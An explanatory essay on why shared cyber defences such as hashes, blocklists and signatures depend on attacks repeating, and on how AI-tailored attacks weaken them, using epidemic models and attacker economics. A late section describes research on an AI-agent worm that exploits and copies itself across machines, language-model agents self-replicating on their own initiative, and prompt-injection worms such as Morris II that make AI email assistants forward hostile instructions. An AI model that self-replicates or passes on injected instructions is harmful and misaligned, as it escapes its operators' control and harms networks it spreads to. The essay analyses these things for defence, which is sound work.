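# Defences that depend on attacks repeating, and what happens when AI tailors each attack to its target

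## What shared defences are and why they need attacks to repeat

A shared defence is any security measure that uses lessons from an attack on one victim to protect others. Antivirus programs, spam filters and lists of dangerous internet addresses all work this way. They depend on the next attack resembling an earlier one in some way that the defence can recognise. Artificial intelligence can affect whether it does, because attackers can use it to create a different attack for each target with little effort.

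In 2025 attackers broke into the infrastructure that hosted Notepad++, a text editor, and used its update mechanism to send malicious programs to a small number of users. While investigating one incident, the security company Rapid7 found a file named update.exe that installed a backdoor, a hidden way to control the machine remotely. Rapid7's *The Chrysalis Backdoor* (2026) gives the file's hash, a string of 64 characters beginning a511be51, which the standard SHA-256 procedure computes from the file's contents. A second company can load that string into its security software, which will then block any file with the same hash from running. The company doesn't need to know how the backdoor works or employ anyone who could work it out.

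If the attackers change one byte of update.exe in a part that the program never uses, the program behaves as before, but its new hash looks unrelated to the old one. Computer Science Wiki shows the effect on a sentence, using SHA-224, a shorter relative of SHA-256. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 730e109b. Adding a full stop produces a hash that begins 619cba8e and differs in 111 of its 224 bits. Two unrelated texts would differ in about 112 bits, so a defence that compares hashes cannot tell that the new file is nearly identical to the old one.

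The Notepad++ attackers changed much more than one byte. *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026), by the security company Kaspersky, lists six more update.exe files from the same campaign, which ran from July to October 2025. Their hashes all differ from each other and from the one Rapid7 published.

A signature is a stored pattern that marks any matching file or message as malicious. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a string of binary code in a virus. An indicator of compromise is a shareable trace of an attack, such as a file hash, an internet address or a domain name. A blocklist is a list of addresses, domains or other identifiers to refuse, usually shared among many defenders. A technique is the way an attacker achieves a step, such as stealing stored passwords, regardless of the tool used. A bespoke attack is made or altered for a single target,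 so some or all of its features occur nowhere else.

Two versions of an attack are different variants if a given defence cannot match one to the other, so the number of variants depends on the defence. For a defence that compares hashes, the seven update.exe files are seven variants. For a defence that compares download addresses, there are fewer, because Kaspersky found three of the files at one address between late July and mid-September. A company that blocked that address after the first file appeared would have stopped the next two.

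### The three steps

Every shared defence begins with somebody noticing an attack, which can take a long time. Kaspersky dates the first malicious Notepad++ update to late July 2025, but nobody scanned its download address on VirusTotal, a public service for checking files and links, until late September. Rapid7 published its findings on 2 February 2026, about three months after the last malicious update that Kaspersky observed. The published hash therefore came too late to block this campaign, and Rapid7 advised companies to search their logs from June to November 2025. Searching past logs is a recognised use of indicators, according to *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), an overview published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet.

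The next step is to extract a feature of the attack and distribute it. Extraction can fail even when defenders know an attack took place. Paine and colleagues point out that if defenders cannot determine where the malicious traffic came from or went, they have nothing to block next time. Distribution is easier, since most indicators fit on a line of text. By 4 February a detection rule for Velociraptor, a program that searches computers for traces of intrusion, combined the indicators from Rapid7 and Kaspersky. The US cybersecurity agency CISA runs a free exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing, through which participants report attempted attacks as they observe them. CISA argues that an organisation that keeps a detection to itself helps its adversaries.

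In the last step, other potential victims check what they receive for the feature. They can do this at a firewall, in a mail system, on each computer, or at the service that looks up domain names. Finding one indicator may take intensive work, but sharing it may protect thousands of organisations, and small firms with no security staff benefit most.

Matching fails when the next attack lacks the feature or when something harmless has it. One hash on Rapid7's list belongs to a genuine program from the antivirus company Bitdefender, which the attackers renamed and used to load their malicious code. That hash will recur whenever attackers reuse the program, but it will also appear on the computers of people who have the program for its intended purpose. A shared defence therefore needs a repeated feature, one that it can recognise in more than one attack and that is rare outside attacks.

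### The levels at which attacks can be alike

Two attacks can differ in every byte and still have much in common. In the Notepad++ campaign, for example, much changed at one level while another stayed the same.

| Level | What two attacks share | The Notepad++ campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Exact file or text | Every byte or every word | Seven update.exe files, seven hashes |
| Structure | The build of a file or the layout of a message | All three chains of infection began with the same type of installer |
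| Infrastructure | Servers, addresses and domain names | Three download addresses in four months |
| Tools | The software that the attacker brings | Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing network security, in two chains and on a machine that Rapid7 examined |
| Techniques | The way of achieving a step | Each chain ran malicious code through a legitimate program, by a different method |
| Goal | What the attacker wants, and how it makes money | Probably espionage, with no ransom or sale to trace |

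Defenders who looked only at the upper rows of this table could easily have missed an attack. Kaspersky warned that companies that had checked for the first published indicators and found nothing were not necessarily safe, because the attacks of July to September had used different addresses, domains and hashes. Its own advice started with more general features: the installer type, an unusual file-sharing site, and a handful of commands that the attackers ran to learn about each machine. Administrators run the same commands in their work, so Kaspersky noted that some of its rules might need adjusting.

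The technique level is less definite than it looks in the table, because people can describe a technique broadly or narrowly. "Running malicious code through a legitimate program" covers all three chains but is too general to base an alarm on. An alarm based on the exact method of the third chain is workable but misses the other two. Whether attackers "repeat their techniques" therefore depends partly on how narrowly the defender describes those techniques.

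The goal can stay the same while everything above it changes, most visibly in crime for profit. Gen Digital's *Promptmorphism* (2026) follows a loader shared by several criminal campaigns. A loader is a small program that arrives first and fetches or unpacks the main malware. Over a few days, its makers moved the payload around the file, split it into pieces and changed the encryption, but the loader kept doing the same job. Gen Digital writes that in such campaigns the later malware, the servers and the way of making money have traditionally stayed steady, because that is where the criminals put their real investment.

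### The Pyramid of Pain

The best-known guide to which of these levels a defender should watch is a diagram by the security analyst David Bianco. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report on a Chinese espionage group, with long appendices of indicators. In *The Pyramid of Pain*, Bianco (2013) complained that almost nobody was using these indicators effectively. Defenders discussed the list of domain names at length but paid little attention to an appendix on the behaviour of more than forty of the group's tools. Bianco argued that a defender who responds to an indicator quickly enough stops the attacker from using it, so an indicator's value depends on how much its loss hurts the attacker.

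The pyramid has six layers, with the least painful loss at the bottom:

1. **Hash values.** Any change to the file, however trivial, produces a new one.
2. **Internet addresses.** An attacker who works through an anonymising service may change address without noticing.
3. **Domain names.** Somebody has to register, pay for and host a new one, and it may take a day or two to become visible across the internet.
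4. **Network and host artefacts.** These are distinctive traces that an attacker's activity leaves, such as a misspelt browser name in web requests. The attacker has to work out which trace gave the tool away, and then fix it.
5. **Tools.** The attacker must find or write a replacement and learn to use it well.
6. **Tactics, techniques and procedures.** The attacker must learn new ways of working, or give up.

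Bianco gives structure no layer of its own. He places fuzzy hashes, which give similar values for similar files, with the tools because they still match after moderate changes to a file. He does not include the attacker's goal at all.

Paine and colleagues consider the same diagram from the defender's side. Indicators near the top are less fragile, because things that are painful for attackers to change tend to last. They are also less precise, since a technique may look much like ordinary administration, while a hash almost never implicates an innocent file. Fragile indicators are still useful, because an attacker who could change a hash may not bother to. Paine and colleagues give the example of APT33, a group that industry analysts consider state-sponsored. A short list of hashes, email subject lines, addresses and domains still gave defenders an effective tool against it. Adams, Daszczyszak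 and Luke (2024) have tried to make the top of the pyramid easier to use. In *Summiting the Pyramid*, they describe a method for building detections that attackers find harder to evade.

The ranking's weakness is that Bianco gave no figures for the layers. He ordered them by his judgement, in 2013, of how much work each change requires. For the upper layers, this is mostly skilled human work: rebuilding a program, writing a new one or learning an unfamiliar method. Language models can now do some of that work. Virtualization Review's *Pyramid of Pain and AI* (2026) concludes that the bottom of the pyramid is breaking down and that almost every attack is, in effect, new to the defender, because attackers can change fake sign-in pages, scripts and domains automatically. Yet the three popular attacks it describes are each a recognisable trick with many variants, so its claim of novelty holds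 for files and domains but not for techniques.

Code that is easier to write could also change the order of the layers. Bianco placed tools above addresses and domains, but Gen Digital treats the loader as disposable and recommends watching for reused infrastructure instead. If a model can rewrite a small program in minutes while attackers still have to rent and configure a new server, losing the server may hurt them more. The evidence is only suggestive. Gen Digital does not establish that a language model wrote the loader it followed, and says that some fast-changing loaders come from templates or manual rewriting. It also reports that constant rewriting introduces bugs and makes malware less reliable.

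At the top of the pyramid, defences force attackers to learn new techniques. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The median account had used Anthropic's models for 16 different techniques, a range that five years earlier might have pointed to a well-resourced group. If a model can supply the knowledge, switching techniques is easier for an attacker than it was. All 13,873 actions in the study fitted categories in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, but this is weak evidence that AI has produced no new techniques, because Anthropic chose accounts whose activity it could map onto the catalogue. Sophos (2026), drawing on its own casework as a security company, concludes that AI speeds up familiar operations and that there is some evidence, though limited, of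 entirely new types of attack.

Bianco has since defended the pyramid in *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, arguing that it remains valid for attacks by AI agents because defenders who detect such an attack once can still fingerprint it, share the fingerprint and block the attack everywhere. A companion essay, *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, lists the resources he expects to stay scarce: the attacker's time, infrastructure that needs human attention to replace, and tools and techniques, which exposure permanently spoils. The argument is stronger for infrastructure than for tools. Exposure may spoil a tool for good, but the attacker only has to replace it, and AI makes that easier. A fingerprint also protects others only if the next attack has the same one.

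### Attackers who repeat themselves and defenders who are alike

Defenders benefit when attackers reuse a file, a server or a trick, because what one victim learned applies to the next. Discussions of sameness in security often confuse this reuse with defenders running the same systems, which helps attackers because an attack that works on one system is likely to work on many.

The attackers in the Notepad++ campaign repeated themselves as little as they could. They targeted about a dozen machines and, by Kaspersky's account, drastically changed their chain of infection about once a month. Their victims included a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT service provider in Vietnam. These organisations had little in common except that they used Notepad++, so whoever controlled the editor's updates had a way into all of them.

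When AI tailors each attack, attacks repeat less, but defenders' systems stay as similar as before. An attacker can therefore keep exploiting one weakness that thousands of organisations share while using different files, addresses and messages against each one. Similarity among defenders also has advantages, which is one reason people have long argued over software monoculture, where systems are so alike that one attack works on most of them. For example, if many organisations use the same security product, its maker can send a new indicator to all of them at once.

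How far a shared defence can survive tailored attacks therefore depends on which feature must repeat from one attack to the next, and how hard it now is for an attacker to vary that feature. A file hash matches only if every byte repeats, and changing a byte took almost no effort even before AI. Defences that look for structure, infrastructure, tools or techniques rely on features that used to take more time and skill to change.

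## How much the first victim protects the rest

A shared defence comes too late for anyone the attack reaches before the first report. How much it helps everyone else depends on how many more targets the same variant reaches, how likely each victim is to notice it, how many others receive the warning, and how long the warning takes. A small model, with illustrative rather than measured numbers, shows how these quantities combine.

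### A model of reuse

Suppose an attacker tries one variant on *n* targets in turn. If the attack succeeds, the target notices and reports it with probability *d*. A share *c* of the targets subscribes to a shared defence, which lets them block the variant as soon as anyone reports it.

The target in position *k* is safe if it subscribes and at least one of the *k* − 1 targets before it made a report. The chance that none of them did is (1 − *d*)ᵏ⁻¹, so target *k* is safe with probability *c* × [1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ⁻¹]. Adding these probabilities for all *n* positions gives the expected number of targets that the defence protects:

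*c* × [*n* − (1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ) / *d*]

The term after the minus sign is the average number of targets that meet the variant before a warning exists, including the one that raises the alarm. In a long campaign it approaches 1/*d*. If one victim in twenty notices and reports the attack, about 20 targets meet it before a warning exists, however many come afterwards.

The table applies the formula to an attacker with 10,000 targets, where *d* is 5% and *c* is 80%. The attacker can use one variant for all the targets or make a new one for each batch.

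| Targets per variant | Variants needed | Share protected, no delay | Share protected, warning 50 targets late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 78% | 74% |
| 100 | 100 | 64% | 25% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 16% | 0% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

With a single variant, the defence protects nearly everyone who subscribes. With a new variant for every 100 targets, defenders have to discover a hundred variants. With ten targets per variant, victims report only 40% of the variants, often when few of the ten targets remain. In the bottom row, each variant has only one target, so reporting it protects nobody else.

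Better detection can compensate for having fewer targets per variant, up to a point. If half of all victims reported what hit them, the defence would protect 64% of targets at ten targets per variant. That is the same share it protects at a hundred targets per variant when one victim in twenty reports. The result depends roughly on *n* × *d*, the number of reports that a variant would generate if nobody blocked it. Defenders can therefore keep up with an attacker who makes ten times as many variants if victims become ten times as likely to report an attack. With only one target per variant, the protected share is zero even if every victim reports, because no later target faces the same variant.

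The model overestimates the protection because it treats each victim's chance of noticing an attack as independent. Organisations with the same security product tend to miss the same attacks. If each victim has a 10% chance of noticing an attack for half of the variants and no chance for the other half, the average is still 5%, but the expected protected share at 10,000 targets per variant falls from 80% to 40%.

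The Notepad++ attackers used three infection chains against about a dozen machines, which puts them near the bottom of the table. At four machines per chain, the formula gives a protected share of about 6%, before accounting for the late warning.

To include delay, suppose the attacker reaches *m* more targets between the first report and when subscribers can use it. A target then benefits only from reports made more than *m* places earlier, so the formula holds with *n* − *m* in place of *n*, and gives zero if *m* is at least *n*. The last column of the table uses *m* = 50. This delay makes almost no difference to a campaign that uses one variant on 10,000 targets, but it removes all protection when each variant goes to ten targets. An attacker who sends everybody the same message at the same moment benefits similarly without varying it, because no report can arrive in time.

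In its 2015 Data Breach Investigations Report, the telecommunications company Verizon published figures on how quickly attacks spread between victims. According to Widup's slides for Verizon, 75% of attacks spread from the first victim to the second within 24 hours. More than 40% did so in less than an hour, according to FedScoop's *3 public sector takeaways from Verizon’s data breach report*. A warning that took a day to circulate would have come too late for the second victim in three cases out of four, even if the first victim had noticed the attack at once.

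These figures are now old, and they don't show how many victims were still to come, which determines how much it matters if a defence misses the second victim. They also cover only attacks that somebody could link to a second victim. Many attacks had no second victim that a defence comparing hashes could recognise, because 70 to 90% of malware samples were unique to one organisation, according to the same Verizon report, as quoted in Unit 42's *2015 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)*.

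### When victims infect each other

In the model above, the attacker picks every target and nothing passes from one victim to the next. Viruses, by contrast, travel with the files or disks that people exchange, and worms copy themselves across a network. Each infected machine becomes a source of attacks, so a defence that blocks one infection also prevents any that would have spread from it.

In epidemiology, the reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when all others are susceptible. If a share *p* of hosts is immune and contacts are random, each infected host causes R0 × (1 − *p*) new infections on average. The outbreak shrinks when that number is below one, which happens when *p* exceeds the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0. For an R0 of 4, the threshold is 75%.

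Above the herd immunity threshold, immune hosts protect susceptible ones. With an R0 of 4 and 80% of hosts immune, each infection causes 0.8 new ones on average, and a single introduction leads to about five infections in total before the chain dies out. At 90% immunity, the total is below two.

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM presented a model of this kind for computer viruses in 1991. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) explains how the IBM models work. Each day an infected machine may pass the virus on, with a probability called the birth rate, and its owner may discover and remove the virus, with a probability called the death rate. A cleaned machine can catch the virus again. The virus can spread widely only if its birth rate exceeds its death rate, which is the same as an R0 above one.

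In a simulation of 100 machines where a virus's birth rate was five times its death rate, infections rose and then levelled off. When the birth rate was 10% below the death rate, the virus reached a few machines and disappeared. Antivirus software raises the death rate, so a signature can push it above the birth rate without making any machine permanently immune.

The IBM group compared the models with six years of records from several hundred thousand PCs. Thousands of viruses existed, but fewer than 10% of them had appeared in real incidents on those PCs. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to viruses that fell below the threshold. A few viruses caused most of the infections. In the year to mid-1995, ten viruses caused over two thirds of all incidents, while most of the other hundred or so turned up only once. This was close to ideal for a shared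 defence, since ten signatures covered most incidents.

Virus reports also helped inside organisations. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* suggests that well-protected businesses had low infection rates because staff who found one infected machine checked its neighbours, so the warning followed the same connections as the virus. In *Computers and epidemiology*, Kephart, White and Chess (1993) also judge central reporting and response within an organisation to be a very effective defence.

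Worldwide, White and colleagues found antivirus software less decisive. The Brain virus, for example, spread when people started their computers from floppy disks, and it declined as hard disks made that rare. In March 1992, crowds of people bought antivirus programs after a press scare about the Michelangelo virus, which would overwrite data on 6 March. They found about three times as many cases of another virus, Stoned, as of Michelangelo. Incidents fell for a few months and then rose again, because one round of cleaning had reduced infections but could not keep the viruses below the threshold.

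The shape of a network can lower the threshold, the rate of spread a virus needs to persist, almost to zero. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) set out to explain why computer viruses persisted for so long at such low levels. Standard theory predicted that a virus would either die out quickly or infect a substantial share of machines, unless its rate of spread was just above the threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Many disappeared within two months, but the survivors had typical lifetimes of about 14 months for some kinds and six to nine for others. Antivirus software for a new virus usually appeared within days or weeks. They concluded that persistence had more to do with how people adopted precautions than with when the software became available.

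They attribute the low levels to hubs, the nodes in a scale-free network that have very many connections while most have few. A hub is likely to catch a virus and can pass it to many other machines, including ones that have just removed it. In the simplest theory, the threshold equals the average number of connections per node divided by the average of the square of that number. As a scale-free network grows, its larger hubs raise the average square without limit, so the threshold falls towards zero.

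For a simulated network with an average of six connections per node, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derived an approximate formula for the share of infected nodes, 2 × exp(−1/(3λ)), where λ is the rate of infection along each connection divided by the rate of cure. The formula gives about 7% when λ is 0.1 and about 0.25% when λ is 0.05. If every node had exactly six connections, the virus would die out at both values, because it would persist only if λ were above about 0.17.

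Making a random half of the nodes immune has the same effect as halving the spreading rate, λ. By this formula, it would cut infections among the rest from about 7% to 0.25% but would not eradicate the virus. Defenders who protect the hubs first can restore a threshold, a spreading rate below which the virus dies out. The survey *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* notes that the limited size of real networks also keeps the threshold above zero.

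### Slammer and automatic defences

The Slammer worm of January 2003 shows how speed can undermine a defence even when it has a perfect feature to match. Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, which an infected machine sent to random internet addresses without waiting for replies. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured its spread from traffic to monitored addresses. In the first minute the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about every 37 minutes for the Code Red worm of 2001. Within ten minutes Slammer had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines. They counted about 75,000 infected machines, which is a lower bound.

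Slammer was easy to recognise because its packets all went to one port, a numbered channel for network traffic. Little essential traffic used that port, so network operators could block it with little disruption, and many did within an hour. Moore and colleagues found that this relieved congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because nearly every susceptible machine already had the worm. A patch had been available since the previous July. In the terms of the reuse model, *n* was very large and the feature repeated exactly, but *m* was almost as large as *n*.

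After Slammer, researchers designed defences to respond without waiting for people. In *Vigilante* (2005), a small share of computers act as detectors. They track data arriving from the network and raise an alarm when that data is about to take control of a program. A detector then broadcasts a self-certifying alert, which contains what a recipient needs to reproduce the attack. The recipient replays the attack in an isolated virtual machine to check whether the program is vulnerable, so it doesn't have to trust the sender. It then builds its own filter from the conditions a message must meet to exploit the flaw.

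The researchers timed this with real worms on a chain of five computers. A vulnerable machine had a verified alert 79 milliseconds after Slammer reached a detector, and about three seconds after Code Red did. They then simulated a network of 500,000 computers in which alerts took about 2.5 seconds to reach almost all the vulnerable ones. With one detector per 1,000 susceptible machines, Slammer, Code Red and the 2003 worm Blaster each infected fewer than 5% of the vulnerable machines, even when infected machines flooded the network with fake alerts. The defence performed worse when the simulated worm spread eight times as fast as Slammer or started from 10,000 machines.

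*Sweeper* (Tucek, Lu and colleagues, 2007) describes a system designed to detect attacks with little enough overhead for ordinary servers. It places a program's data at random positions in memory, so that most attacks crash the program instead of taking it over. It also saves the program's state at short intervals. After a crash, it goes back to a saved state, replays the recent messages under much closer inspection, and identifies the instruction the attack exploited. It then produces an "antibody", a small check on that instruction, and sends it to other machines. In tests on real vulnerabilities, the first antibody was ready within 60 milliseconds, and normal operation slowed by about 1%.

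Tucek and colleagues distinguish producers, which run the full system, from consumers, which only receive antibodies. In their model, the number of infected machines *I* grows at the rate β*I*(1 − α − *I*/*N*), where *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, α the share of producers and β the number of vulnerable machines that each infected one contacts per second. Growth stops when the antibody arrives, a fixed response time after the worm first contacts a producer.

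The model predicts that a worm like Slammer would infect 15% of 100,000 vulnerable machines if ten of them were producers and the response took five seconds. One machine in 10,000 is a producer, so the worm infects about 10,000 machines, or 10%, before it reaches one, and about 5,000 more in the next five seconds. The reuse formula helps to explain this result, with 1/α in place of 1/*d*, where α is the fraction of machines that are producers. But here the delay multiplies the losses instead of adding to them, because every infected machine keeps attacking.

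A worm that carried a list of vulnerable addresses could spread ten thousand times as fast as Slammer, and in the model it infects everybody within hundredths of a second. Antibodies alone cannot stop such a worm, but the random memory layout also helps, because the diversity it creates slows the spread. If only one attempt in 4,096 succeeds, ten producers and a response time of five seconds keep infections below 1%. With a response time of ten seconds the figure is 5%, and for a worm four times faster still it is 40%. These figures come from equations that assume every consumer receives the antibody at the same instant. Neither system helps against attacks that exploit no software flaw, such as a message that tricks someone into giving away a password.

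### Variants and strains

The threshold of 1 − 1/R0 assumes that the defence recognises every copy of the attack. Suppose it recognises only a share *s* of variants, and each attempted infection uses a random variant. If a share *c* of hosts has the defence, it stops a share *c* × *s* of attempts, and each infected host causes R0 × (1 − *c* × *s*) new infections. To bring this below one, *c* must exceed (1 − 1/R0)/*s*.

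With an R0 of 4, a defence that recognises every variant needs 75% coverage to stop the spread, and one that recognises 90% of variants needs 83%. A defence that recognises half of them would need 150%, which is impossible. Even if every host had it, each infection would still cause two more on average. At this R0, a defence that recognises less than 75% of variants can't stop the spread even at full coverage.

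The outcome is worse if copies resemble their parents, as they do in most malware and in living pathogens. The recognised variants die out, but the others keep spreading at their full R0 through hosts whose defences cannot recognise them. The average *s* at the start is then a poor predictor of later spread.

Vaccination offers examples of both situations. One vaccine protects against all strains of measles, so health authorities can concentrate on vaccinating enough people. The bacterium pneumococcus has about a hundred known types, and the infant vaccine that the United States introduced in 2000 covered seven. Disease from those seven fell sharply, while other types became more common. Manufacturers responded with vaccines against more types, much as antivirus companies add signatures. Influenza changes so fast that they revise its vaccine every year.

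The filters in *Vigilante* match the conditions for exploiting a flaw and ignore the rest of the worm, much as a vaccine targets a part of the pathogen that all strains share and cannot easily change. The general filter for Slammer catches every variation of the attack on the flaw Slammer exploited. The filters for Blaster and Code Red catch those worms however their own code is changed, but an attacker could evade the filters by rearranging parts of the message that carries the code. At the level of the flaw, *s* was therefore close to one for these worms, although their file hashes could vary without limit.

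### Worms that devise an attack for each machine

The first victim protects the rest less when a worm can use many different flaws. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of methods for breaking in, so patching the flaws those methods used was enough to stop them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe an experimental worm they built without a fixed set. An AI agent examines each machine, plans an attack on it, and revises the plan if the attack fails. The agent runs on a language model that anyone can download and that fits on a single graphics processor. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable processor, it installs the model there, and weaker machines send their queries to that copy. The worm therefore doesn't need an AI company's service, and the attacker pays nothing for the computing.

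The researchers planted common vulnerabilities in an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux and Windows systems and small connected devices, and then released the worm into it. Over 15 seven-day runs, the worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines per run and copied itself to 20.4. Copies made further copies for about five generations, and in some runs for seven. The worm also read published advisories during the runs and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after the model's training had ended.

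A filter for one flaw closes one of this worm's routes into a machine, but the agent can look for another. A shared defence built on such filters would have a low *s*, however well each filter worked. But the worm also copies the agent's program to every machine it infects and the language model to some of them, and the machines exchange queries over the network. Defenders could look for all three. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so their experiment doesn't show how much of this an attacker could disguise or vary.

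The worm was also far slower than Slammer, reaching about twenty machines in a week. At that pace, a defence that takes hours could still protect most of a large network, provided the attacks share a feature that the defence can distribute to other machines. The experiment doesn't give an R0 for real networks, because the researchers had made every machine vulnerable and the worm soon had few machines left to try.

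*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes two ways such an outbreak could begin: somebody releases a worm on purpose, or an AI agent starts copying itself on its own initiative. In either case, defenders would face a scattered population of agents with no single way to shut them all down, and would have to bring the reproduction number below one, as with a disease.

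Attacks can also spread between AI agents as text. Researchers earlier built Morris II, a set of instructions that made AI email assistants forward it to others. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that persists in the agents it reaches and spreads over several steps through a production-scale system of connected agents. A defence that depends on repetition would have to recognise either the wording of the instructions or the behaviour they cause. A language model can easily change the wording, but every version must still tell the agent to pass the message on.

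### Where the comparison with disease fails

Most phishing messages, and many break-ins, come straight from the attacker. One victim does not infect the next, so there is no R0 and no threshold, and the defence protects only the targets that have it. Raising coverage from 70% to 80% saves one more target in ten from a direct attack that the defence recognises. Against a worm with an R0 of 4, the same increase is enough to make a growing outbreak die out.

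A mediocre defence can therefore also be worth having. A filter that recognises half of all variants could never contain that worm, but it would block half the direct attacks on its users. People without the filter gain nothing from their neighbours' protection and may suffer more if attackers turn to them instead. They can benefit only from an earlier report that reaches them.

Pathogens vary by chance, and selection favours the variants that escape immunity. An attacker, by contrast, can test a new variant against popular security products before releasing it. A defence may therefore recognise a smaller share of future variants than it did of last month's, even if attackers make no more variants than before.

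Many intrusions combine direct attack and contagion, as when an attacker breaks into a company and then releases a worm on its network. White and colleagues separated the rate at which viruses entered an organisation from their spread inside it, and the same division applies here. Inside the company, discovering the first infected machine can protect the rest if it leads to a fast response. A threshold applies to spread within the company but not between companies.

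## What it costs to make an attack different for each target

Attackers have usually repeated themselves, even though repetition helps defenders, because most of the work in an attack comes before it reaches the first victim. They have to find a flaw, write code to exploit it and set up servers. Reusing the attack on another thousand machines then takes almost no extra work, whereas making a second version means redoing part of the original work.

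The security researchers Allodi and Massacci modelled this choice for attackers who target many machines. In their model, attackers put off developing new exploits, the code that takes advantage of flaws, because the initial cost is high. The model predicts that these attackers will use only one vulnerability per software version, mostly choose easily exploited ones, and be slow to adopt new ones. A large dataset of observed attacks supported these predictions, so one patch or filter could stop many attacks.

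### Scalable and targeted attacks

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) of Microsoft Research divided attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. The total cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, hardly depends on that number. A targeted attack needs separate effort for each victim, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much.

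Herley illustrates the difference with a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign just broke even, it also cost $2,800. An attacker who paid for an hour of minimum-wage work on each person could reach 386 people for that money, or about one for every 900,000 emails the campaign sent.

To earn as much as the spammer, the targeted attacker must succeed more often, take more from each victim, or both. The condition is:

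(*Y*ₜ / *Y*ₛ) × (*V*ₜ / *V*ₛ) ≥ *N*ₛ / *N*ₜ

Here *N* is the number of people reached, *Y* the share of them on whom the attack succeeds, and *V* the average amount taken from each victim. The subscripts stand for targeted and scalable. If the scalable attack reaches 10,000 times as many people, and the targeted attack takes 1,000 times as much per victim, the targeted attack's success rate must also be ten times as high.

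A higher success rate alone cannot make up for a gap this large. Herley cites research in which generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%. That is 4.5 times as many, which is little help to an attacker who reaches 100,000 times fewer people. Spammers could not afford to personalise their messages either. The campaign in Herley's example earned $0.000008 per message, so making each message 4.5 times as effective would have added less than $0.00003.

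The targeted attacker therefore needs richer victims. Wealth must be concentrated in a few people and visible to the attacker. According to Herley, fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth. An attacker who has to spend effort on each victim ignores nearly everyone else. Herley offers this as a reason so many people neglect security and come to no harm.

Most people have therefore been protected in two ways. Shared defences work best against scalable attacks, which are easy to notice because they reach millions of people. Shared defences handle targeted attacks badly, but most of those have cost too much to be worth attempting against most people. Cheaper tailoring weakens both protections, because attackers can afford to target more people and can repeat fewer features from one attack to the next.

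### When a person is worth attacking

For an attacker who wants money, a person is worth attacking if

*chance of success* × *value* > *cost of the attempt*

where the value is the amount the attacker could actually extract. Suppose that an attempt succeeds 1% of the time and that there are a million possible victims. Suppose also that their values follow a Pareto distribution, a standard description of wealth in which a few people hold a large share, with a minimum of $100 and an exponent of 1.5. The number of people worth more than *V* dollars is then 1,000,000 × (100/*V*)^1.5. These are all assumed figures, chosen to show how the number of victims depends on cost.

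| Cost per attempt | Value needed to break even | People worth attacking | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5,000 | 2,800 | $280,000 |
| $10 | $1,000 | 32,000 | $630,000 |
| $5 | $500 | 89,000 | $890,000 |
| $1 | $100 | 1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

At $50 per attempt, 99.7% of people are safe whether or not they take precautions. Each tenfold fall in cost multiplies the number of people worth attacking by about 32, until the attacker can profit from everyone. A higher chance of success has the same effect as a lower cost. If personalised messages raised the chance of success from 1% to 4.5%, an attacker who spent $50 per attempt could profitably attack 27,000 people instead of 2,800.

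The table assumes that the attacker can see what each person is worth. The average value in this population is $300, so an attempt on somebody chosen at random brings in $3 on average. An attacker who cannot tell rich from poor would lose an average of $47 on each $50 attempt, and would attack nobody until the cost fell below $3, when attacking everybody would become profitable.

### Attackers pay for false positives

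Rich people may still be bad targets, because some will see through the attack and some have money the attacker can't reach. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) examines what attackers lose by choosing targets badly. On a website that catalogues scam emails, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the promised money and 34% named another West African country. Many readers associate Nigeria with this fraud, and a scammer could just as easily claim to be writing from Switzerland.

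Sending the first email costs a scammer almost nothing, but the scammer must then correspond at length with everyone who answers. People who answer and then back out are false positives, who take up the scammer's time and pay nothing. Herley argues that an absurd story keeps them from answering. It would also lose the scammer some victims, but a higher proportion of the people who reply would be gullible.

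Attacking everyone pays only if the share of viable targets, those who would yield a profit, exceeds *C*/(*G* + *C*). Here *C* is the cost of an attempt and *G* is the net gain from a viable target. If 1% of people are viable, *G* must be more than 99 times *C*. If viable targets are rarer than this, the attacker has to choose whom to attack, and choosing well soon becomes very difficult. In one of Herley's calculations, when viable targets are ten times rarer, the attacker finds less than a thousandth as many victims. The attacker also needs many past victims to learn what a good target looks like.

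An attacker with little money may give up before finding a victim. Herley considers an attacker with $10,000 who spends $20 per attempt when one target in a thousand is viable. That budget covers 500 attempts, and there is a 60% chance that none succeeds. At 20 cents per attempt, it would cover 50,000 attempts and yield about 50 victims.

Herley suggests that defenders could exploit this sensitivity with decoys, such as phantom bank accounts, which waste attackers' effort and make viable targets rarer. Cheaper attempts undermine this defence too, because if *C* falls a hundredfold, defenders need roughly a hundred times as many decoys to make the attack unprofitable.

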